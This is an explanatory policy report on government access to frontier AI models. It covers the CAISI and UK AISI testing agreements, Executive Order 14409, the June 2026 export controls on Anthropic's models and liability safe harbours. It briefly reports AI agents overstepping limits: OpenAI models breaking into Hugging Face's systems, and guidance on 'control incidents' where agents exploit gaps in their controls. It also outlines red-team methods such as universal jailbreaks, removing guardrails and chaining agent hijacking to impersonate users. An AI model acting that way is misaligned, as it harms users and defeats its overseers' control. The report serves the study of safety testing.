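# How governments can bring frontier AI labs into safety and policy work, and what it costs to exclude them

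## What do governments and frontier AI labs want from each other?

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do tasks as different as writing software and analysing contracts. The leading American examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Few companies develop such models because doing so takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, uses "frontier model" for the most capable of the general-purpose models that require such resources. Its examples from March 2025 include Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent as well as the American ones.

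Governments take an interest in frontier AI because a model that helps a bank find holes in its software can help a thief find them too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is largely responsible for measuring such abilities. It tests models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons. The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both it and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), depend on agreements with the labs.

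Some frontier labs say that reducing severe AI risk is central to their purpose, and they limit what customers may do with their models accordingly. "Safety-focused lab" is a convenient name for such a company, but it is the lab's own description, and others dispute it. Anthropic is the usual example. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, called it "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" while reporting that a leaked bill had put the company on the defensive. OpenAI makes a similar claim. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to hold back models.

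### What a government cannot easily get on its own

American road-safety officials can crash a car with a dummy inside and publish the result. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) uses that example to show how AI testing differs. Anyone can buy a car, and a government can also buy access to an AI model once it is on sale. Sometimes it doesn't even need to buy access. DeepSeek puts its models online for anyone to download, and CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions. But the leading American labs mostly keep their best models on servers they control, and they decide who sees which version and when.

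So a government that wants to examine a model before its public release must ask the lab for access. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. If officials find a dangerous ability before release, they can ask the lab for changes, whereas after release they can only limit the damage.

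Evaluators also need versions of the models that ordinary customers can't buy. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around the models. If the public version refuses to help an evaluator break into a network, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. The difference matters if someone finds a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, or steals the model and removes them. NIST reports that, for this reason, developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

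Incident records are a third gap. When a model does something its makers did not intend, the evidence is mostly in the lab's own logs, and outsiders learn of the incident if a victim notices or the lab discloses it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfect safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, so authorities need a system for collecting reports of problems with models in use. They also describe the industry as persistently opaque about where its training data comes from, how it tests models before release and what happens to them afterwards.

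Governments also want the labs' staff. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. The people who understand the models best tend to be those who built them. CAISI has $10 million a year to compete for such staff, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 it recruited Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to run the centre. He lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google,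 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Governments could reduce their dependence on the labs. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the government's test standards, since they have secure facilities and relevant staff and take no money from the developers. That would supply expertise but not access to the models, which a legislature could compel. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills, one of which would place government evaluators inside the companies. In December 2026 that bill was still a discussion draft, and the US government's early access to models depended on the labs' consent.

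### What the labs want in return

The most obvious thing labs want from governments is money. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A lab that the Pentagon bars can lose more than its own contract, because Pentagon contractors must also stop using the lab's products in their Pentagon work.

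Labs also want to know what the law will require of them. Bommasani and colleagues count hundreds of AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024 alone, and they treat consistency between states as critical to keeping compliance costs down. Federal policy has also been hard to read. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House said on 3 August 2026 it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use, or a starting date. The text was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so anyone outside the talks had to guess what taking part would involve.

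Governments have security knowledge that companies cannot get by hiring. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI brings technical, scientific and national security expertise that complements the company's own testing (NewsGhana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use intelligence they could not show a company in an open meeting.

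The wish for a say in the rules and the wish to avoid delay were both evident in May 2026. President Trump had invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign an executive order on testing frontier models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he called the event off after Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, pressed him overnight to drop the draft. Trump said he cancelled because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as quoted in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

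The signed order shortened the government's early access to models, one of its few changes from the May draft. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer could pass it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length mattered to developers even though the framework is voluntary, because a rival may release a better model while theirs waits.

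The labs differ in how much they want each of these things. Musk and Zuckerberg fought a voluntary order, while OpenAI later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A government may therefore get opposite advice depending on which labs it consults.

### Four roles of one government

Labs find it hard to deal with a government partly because it has several roles at once. It tests models, for example through CAISI or an intelligence agency, and it buys them, as the Pentagon does. It also passes laws and issues export controls, which companies must follow whether or not they agree. At the same time, it promotes the industry because it wants it to grow and beat foreign competitors.

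Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), mixes at least two of these roles. It opens by promoting the industry ("we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation"), then sets up a testing scheme in which the National Security Agency, which is responsible for signals intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* stresses.

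Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from its recently launched model Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The same government, along with UK AISI and private testers, had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to ensure it complied. It said that the government's letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak that exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic added safeguards and agreed to give officials early access to future models that bear on national security, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic znovu zpřístupnil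 Fable a Mythos*, a Czech news report.

The testing and the ban need not contradict each other. Thousands of hours of attacks can miss a technique, and Anthropic doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak. But cooperating with government testing did not protect the company from government restrictions, and neither did the government's promise to keep regulation light.

### Taking part and being left out

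A lab can take part in a government's work on AI safety by giving access for tests, doing joint research or advising on policy. When a lab gives access to a model, government staff examine it and gather their own evidence. In joint research, staff from both sides work on a shared problem, such as how to measure a model's hacking ability or how to secure the model against theft. Both sides learn methods, and the government's staff become better testers. Policy advice includes comments on a draft order, testimony to a committee and proposed bills. It can be very well informed, but it gives officials no access to a model, and they often cannot check what they are told. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments use industry expertise while building independent means of verifying companies' safety claims.

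A government can exclude a lab in three ways. If it excludes the lab from contracts, the lab is no longer a supplier and the government loses a product. If it excludes the lab from testing and research, which tend to go together because the same CAISI agreements cover both, it loses evidence about a model. If it leaves the lab out of policy discussions, by not inviting it to meetings or not seeking its views on a draft, it loses informed advice.

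A government can exclude a lab from one of these and keep it in the others. Anthropic's position in 2026 is the clearest example. The Pentagon formally barred the company from its supply chain on 3 March (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026), after a dispute over limits on military use. Two months later Anthropic was still in CAISI's testing programme under a renegotiated agreement, according to Tom's Hardware. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a voluntary safety accord with the president, who had wanted the company's tools out of government. On 3 December the company met administration officials to discuss how to carry out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed the same accord, but Tom's Hardware did not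 list Meta among the labs with CAISI agreements in May.

The channels do affect one another. The unease about Burns's ties to Anthropic arose while the Pentagon and the company were in court, and the testing centre lost a director because of it. The Pentagon may also still be open to buying from Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court brief in which 17 former national security officials pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in the company's Mythos model. A claim that a government has "excluded" a lab is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the government excluded it, and from what.

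### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House.
- Late 2023: Britain and the United States announce their AI safety institutes.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US institute.
- June 2025: the Trump administration renames the US institute CAISI.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan; Anthropic signs its Pentagon contract.
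- 3 March 2026: the Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 to 30 June 2026: an export-control directive keeps Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.
- 3 August 2026: the White House announces that its testing framework is final.
- August 2026: a federal judge in San Francisco finds one of two designations of Anthropic unlawful.
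- 25 September 2026: an appeals court in Washington upholds the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.
- 29 September 2026: six technology chief executives sign the voluntary accord with Trump.
- October 2026: Trump creates a task force on AI, the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, the starting point of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
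- 18 November 2026: the administration opposes a rehearing of Anthropic's case, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.
- 3 December 2026: the accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December.
- 4 December 2026: Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills on the table in Congress.

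## How do voluntary testing agreements work, and what have they produced?

A voluntary testing agreement is a memorandum that sets out how a lab will give a government body access to its models and how that body will report its findings. The best-known use is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. The American agreements also cover tests after release, which have produced at least one of the most serious findings so far.

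### The agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

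The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model, which came out on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the tests and some findings from each area, and the institutes published a longer technical report alongside it.

The agreements outlasted the administration that signed them. CAISI renegotiated both to fit instructions from the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST did not explain what had changed, but its announcements were mostly about safety risks in 2024 and mostly about national security in 2026. It also wrote in 2026 that the agreements would help officials understand "the state of international AI competition".

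When NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had been added, it also said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That figure is hard to interpret because it may include tests of models already on sale, and NIST did not say which models CAISI had tested or how often a lab changed something as a result. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the government website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded when Reuters asked about it.

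### One evaluation from start to finish

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. Both CAISI and UK AISI tested it. The main public account of their work is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Under an existing agreement, OpenAI and CAISI had spent about a year testing how much the company's models could help with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons. In July they extended the work to the product's security, particularly whether an attacker could make the agent act against its user.

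OpenAI then gave the testers access. CAISI got the agent early, so that its team could learn how the system worked. UK AISI had a different task, which was to see whether people could get around the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI gave it much more:

- versions of the models with certain guardrails removed
- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- the company's internal guidance on biological misuse
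- the "chain of thought", or written-out reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for OpenAI

OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests so that UK AISI could examine the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

CAISI's team, which combined specialists in AI agents and in ordinary cybersecurity, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. The team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It later found that an attacker could combine the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, take over the computer the agent was using for that session, and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time.

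CAISI can run some tests in classified settings, although OpenAI mentions none in this case. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes from across government.

CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI attacked a prototype repeatedly, and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks. The two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August.

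The last step was publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted similar accounts on 12 September 2025. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute also referred readers to those posts, so the public learned what the government testers had found from the companies whose products they had tested.

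### What the testers found

UK AISI looked for "universal jailbreaks" in OpenAI's biological safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain parts of its filters.

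Near the end of the work, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering many warnings. OpenAI expects that, through its monitoring, it would have noticed and eventually banned a real attacker who triggered that many. It reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start.

Anthropic asked both institutes to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. The company supplied models with protection ranging from none to full safeguards, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong protection. Testers could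 also see the classifiers' score for each attempt, so they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to a successful attack.

The testers found several ways to disguise forbidden requests. One universal jailbreak exposed a class of weaknesses, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

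These results are good evidence that access helps. CAISI found both flaws in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had tested it internally and released it. Both companies also concluded that a continuing relationship is more productive than a single test before launch, because testers need time to learn how a system works.

The benefit of this access is much harder to measure. OpenAI says some of the failures UK AISI found would have been far harder to find for a malicious user without the same access and expertise. A count of flaws therefore overstates what ordinary attackers could have done, though it may fairly indicate what a well-resourced state could do. The accounts also don't show how much government testing added to what the labs would have found anyway. OpenAI put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report problems,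 but neither company published figures that would allow a comparison with the governments' findings.

The labs also chose what to disclose. Neither mentions declining to fix a weakness or delaying a release because of a finding, and outsiders can't tell whether either happened.

A later case shows how much testing before release can miss. Anthropic's Fable 5 underwent thousands of hours of attacks before its launch on 9 June 2026. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies then found a way around its safeguards. It said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which is far more serious than the minor flaws Anthropic described. Amazon did not confirm its role and said it does not share details of its discussions with governments about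 security risks. Outsiders would need the test results to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

### British access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 its access was at least as good as CAISI's. AISI says its work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers secure their systems. That security help gives a lab a reason to cooperate with a foreign government that has no authority over most of its business.

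The voluntary arrangement is fragile. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Mythos 5.1, out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. Only selected American organisations could use the model at that point. UK AISI can still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

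Only three months earlier, UK AISI had tested Fable 5 before its release, but that did not secure access to the next model. A government that relies on a voluntary agreement has to be ready for the lab to make an exception. The lab is most likely to want one for its most sensitive model, which is also the one the government most wants to see.

### What stays secret

Some secrecy is unavoidable. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. A test also loses its value once its questions are public, because models may learn the answers in training.

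In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, introduced DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 questions, which cover chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale withheld the data but published results for roughly 30 models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

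Governments also share what testers learn through general guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for labs whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. The practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

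The guidance introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas an ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system. If an outsider tricks an agent into doing something harmful, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The agencies advise labs to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit gaps in their controls, to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and to notify the government.

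DualChem and the guidance are useful, but they reveal little about CAISI's pre-release evaluations of particular models. Outsiders don't know how many of the 40 or more evaluations found a serious problem, whether a lab ever released a model against the testers' advice, or whether CAISI holds every lab to the same standard. A hospital choosing between two models can't learn whether CAISI found one easier to misuse. This information became scarcer in 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

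### Who can stop a release

Under these agreements, CAISI and UK AISI can report a problem and recommend a fix, but only the lab can decide whether to fix it, delay the model or release it as it is. NIST itself refers to "voluntary product improvements".

The US government also has powers separate from the testing agreements. Its order of 12 June against Anthropic's models, for example, relied on export controls. The order was blunt enough to affect the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 selected organisations before it lifted the remaining controls.

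Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, DW reported when the controls on Anthropic's models ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with the government. Such a request has no legal force, but a lab that has seen the government take a competitor's products off the market may not feel free to refuse. The line between voluntary and compulsory is therefore less clear in practice than in the agreements.

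### Executive Order 14409

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing before release, alongside CAISI's agreements. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set it up.

They first had to develop the classified benchmark, which tests a model's hacking abilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

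The White House text covers less than CAISI's agreements do. Its threshold depends on cyber capabilities alone, so a model would not be covered for being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. CAISI does not appear in the text, though only four weeks earlier the Commerce Department had presented it as the industry's main point of contact for testing. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role on the department's behalf.

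The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early

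The order does not define trusted partners, but their purpose is fairly clear. If a new model can find holes in software, the people who run banks and power grids need time to use it on their own systems before criminals can use it to attack them. Section 2 supports the same aim by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

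Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners. Press reports often describe them as running up to the public release. If a lab plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, government access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public launch. A lab with a separate stage for trusted partners could therefore have considerably more than 30 days to make fixes before the public launch.

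The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, which reassured some critics of regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed its voluntary character (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the disclaimer applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves the authority departments already have under other laws, which is why the export-control directive ten days later did not conflict with the order. Under Section 5, companies also gain no rights from the order that they could enforce against the government, so a lab whose secrets leaked during a review would have to rely on some other law.

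Londoño also complained that the order didn't make clear how the government would choose the covered models and the trusted partners. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August officials went through the final version with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies among those attending. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so participants have been relying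 on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of government, rather than a single office, would take part in the review.

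Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that match what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix difficult problems. The labs found in 2025 that testers needed months of familiarity to find the hardest flaws.

A month later, participants still did not know how to approach the government with a model, who would review it or what counted as covered. One of them told Axios that the definition amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. That gap became obvious in July, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review shortly before release can come too late, because a model may do such damage while the lab is still developing or testing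 it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

The administration maintains that it has no duty to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require anyone to release the framework. An official told Axios that the government was not "going to broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, since a lab could train a model to score just below a known threshold. That argument is weaker for the rules on who may use a submitted model, how the government protects it and how a company becomes a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

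The secrecy causes practical problems for those outside the talks. Allied governments could not tell whether they might qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Developers with less advanced models did not know what they would have to do if their next one was advanced enough to be covered. Outsiders also cannot read the text, so they cannot check whether its 30-day period ends at the public release, as in press reports, or at the release to trusted partners, as in the order.

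The White House does not appear to have published the framework since. By early December 2026, its public statements were about the accord that six companies had signed in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the accord is a separate, one-page document. The accord does not answer the open questions about government access. Labs did not wait for the framework to give the government early access. Google said on 21 July, before the framework was finished, that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

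## What can a government offer labs that take part?

Voluntary agreements last only while labs see a reason to keep them. A lab weighs the benefits of taking part against the drawbacks, and considers the possible consequences of refusing. Writing this comparison as an inequality makes it easier to see what each government offer changes.

### The decision to join

A lab takes part when:

B + pF ≥ C + qL

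- B is the direct benefit of taking part, such as legal protection or useful intelligence.
- p is the chance that the lab faces a penalty or a stricter law if it stays out.
- F is the cost of that penalty or law.
- C is the cost of joining.
- q is the chance that dealing with the government leads to a damaging dispute.
- L is the loss from such a dispute.

The role of p comes from *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a 1998 article by the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli. It models a polluter that can agree to cut its pollution or refuse and risk a law. The polluter compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law, weighted by the chance that the law passes. The government can also offer a subsidy, which works like B. In the model, voluntary agreements can leave the environment better or worse off, depending partly on how strong the threat is and who has more bargaining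 power.

This report adds the terms q and L, which matter for AI because a lab that works closely with a government may also become its target, as Anthropic did in 2026.

Taking part requires a good deal of preparation from labs. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised developers to check their protections for confidential information before giving the US government early access to a model. It also advised them to review who can use their unreleased models and to keep records of their release decisions.

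Some invented figures show how the condition works. Let B be 10, F 100, C 40 and L 150.

| Situation | p | q | B + pF | C + qL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak threat | 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Stays out |
| Stronger threat | 0.4 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Joins |
| Stronger threat, some risk of a dispute | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50 | 55 | Stays out |

In the last case, the government could win the lab back by adding 5 to B or by raising p to 0.45. It could also reduce the chance of a dispute from one in ten to one in fifteen. Reducing that chance might cost almost no money, but officials would have to give up some freedom, for example by promising written notice and time to fix a problem before they punish anyone.

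These measures can also work against each other. If officials make the threat more credible by suddenly punishing one lab, other labs may raise their estimates of both p and q.

Real labs don't know these numbers, and each lab's choice affects the others. If most labs join, legislators may see less need for a law, so a lab that stays out benefits from its rivals' cooperation. A government therefore has reason to prefer benefits it can limit to participants. Contracts are one such benefit, but they give the government so much power over a supplier that they need separate treatment.

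### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is legal protection for a company that meets stated conditions. For example, a lab that had passed an audit might have a complete defence if someone sued it over harm from its model. A safe harbour costs the government little up front and is worth most to a lab that fears large damages.

California began with a strong version of this idea and enacted a much weaker one. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 originally provided for private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, to certify AI models. Suppose criminals use a certified model to wreck a factory's machines, and the owner sues the developer. Under an early version of the bill, the developer could have defeated the claim by proving that the model was certified, a protection that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called civil immunity. Legislators later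 reduced it to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the owner could try to disprove. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows the successive versions.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can show the audit to the court but has no guarantee of protection. A legal analysis in Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), calls the quoted phrase unclear and suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

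An audit could also help the factory owner. Under AB 1405, a companion law that Newsom signed the same day, an audit report has to describe any deficiencies and how to remedy them. If an auditor had found the weakness that the criminals used and the developer had left it open, the factory owner would want the court to see the report. This gives a lab a reason to fix what an auditor finds, but it could discourage a lab worried about lawsuits from hiring an auditor at all, since audits are voluntary under SB 813.

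The clause covers only audits that follow "a standard identified" under the law, so its value depends on the standard. BSA, a software industry trade group, welcomed 24 August amendments that removed the state's duty to develop minimum safety standards. The state will use existing standards instead, and some of those may require little of a frontier lab. Newsom has since ordered officials to publish the criteria for state-approved auditors by 1 May 2027. These auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

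Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while BSA opposed them because they would give California its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready. OpenAI's support suggests that weak legal protection did not deter a leading lab, although the company may have had other reasons, since it was also calling for mandatory national rules.

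A federal proposal would give developers stronger protection over a narrower area. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from lawsuits over a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before release:

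- a "model card", which describes the product's training data, tests, limits and safeguards
- a "model specification", which contains the instructions that set its intended behaviour

The developer would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures. It could black out trade secrets in the specification only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it would have to justify each omission in writing. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update the documents. If missing that deadline caused harm, it would lose its immunity for that harm.

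Suppose a doctor prescribes the wrong dose of a drug because an AI product recommended it. If the developer had met the conditions, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. Lummis denied that this amounted to blanket immunity. She argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that professionals need the published information to choose their tools well and should stand behind their own advice.

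The bill would reward disclosure more than safety. A careless developer could still qualify by describing its product's faults accurately, because carelessness usually doesn't amount to recklessness. The bill also concerns mistakes in professional work, so it would do little about someone using a model to break into a power company.

The main weakness of safe harbours is that if a lab does not pay for the harm it causes, the victim often does, and the lab has less reason to do more than the conditions require. A safe harbour therefore makes sense only if its conditions are demanding enough to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would.

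A government can also use a safe harbour to protect people who test models. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this for outside evaluators because it could reveal problems that labs do not disclose. It would make the government less dependent on the labs that take part, though it would not persuade any lab to join.

### Freedom from state laws

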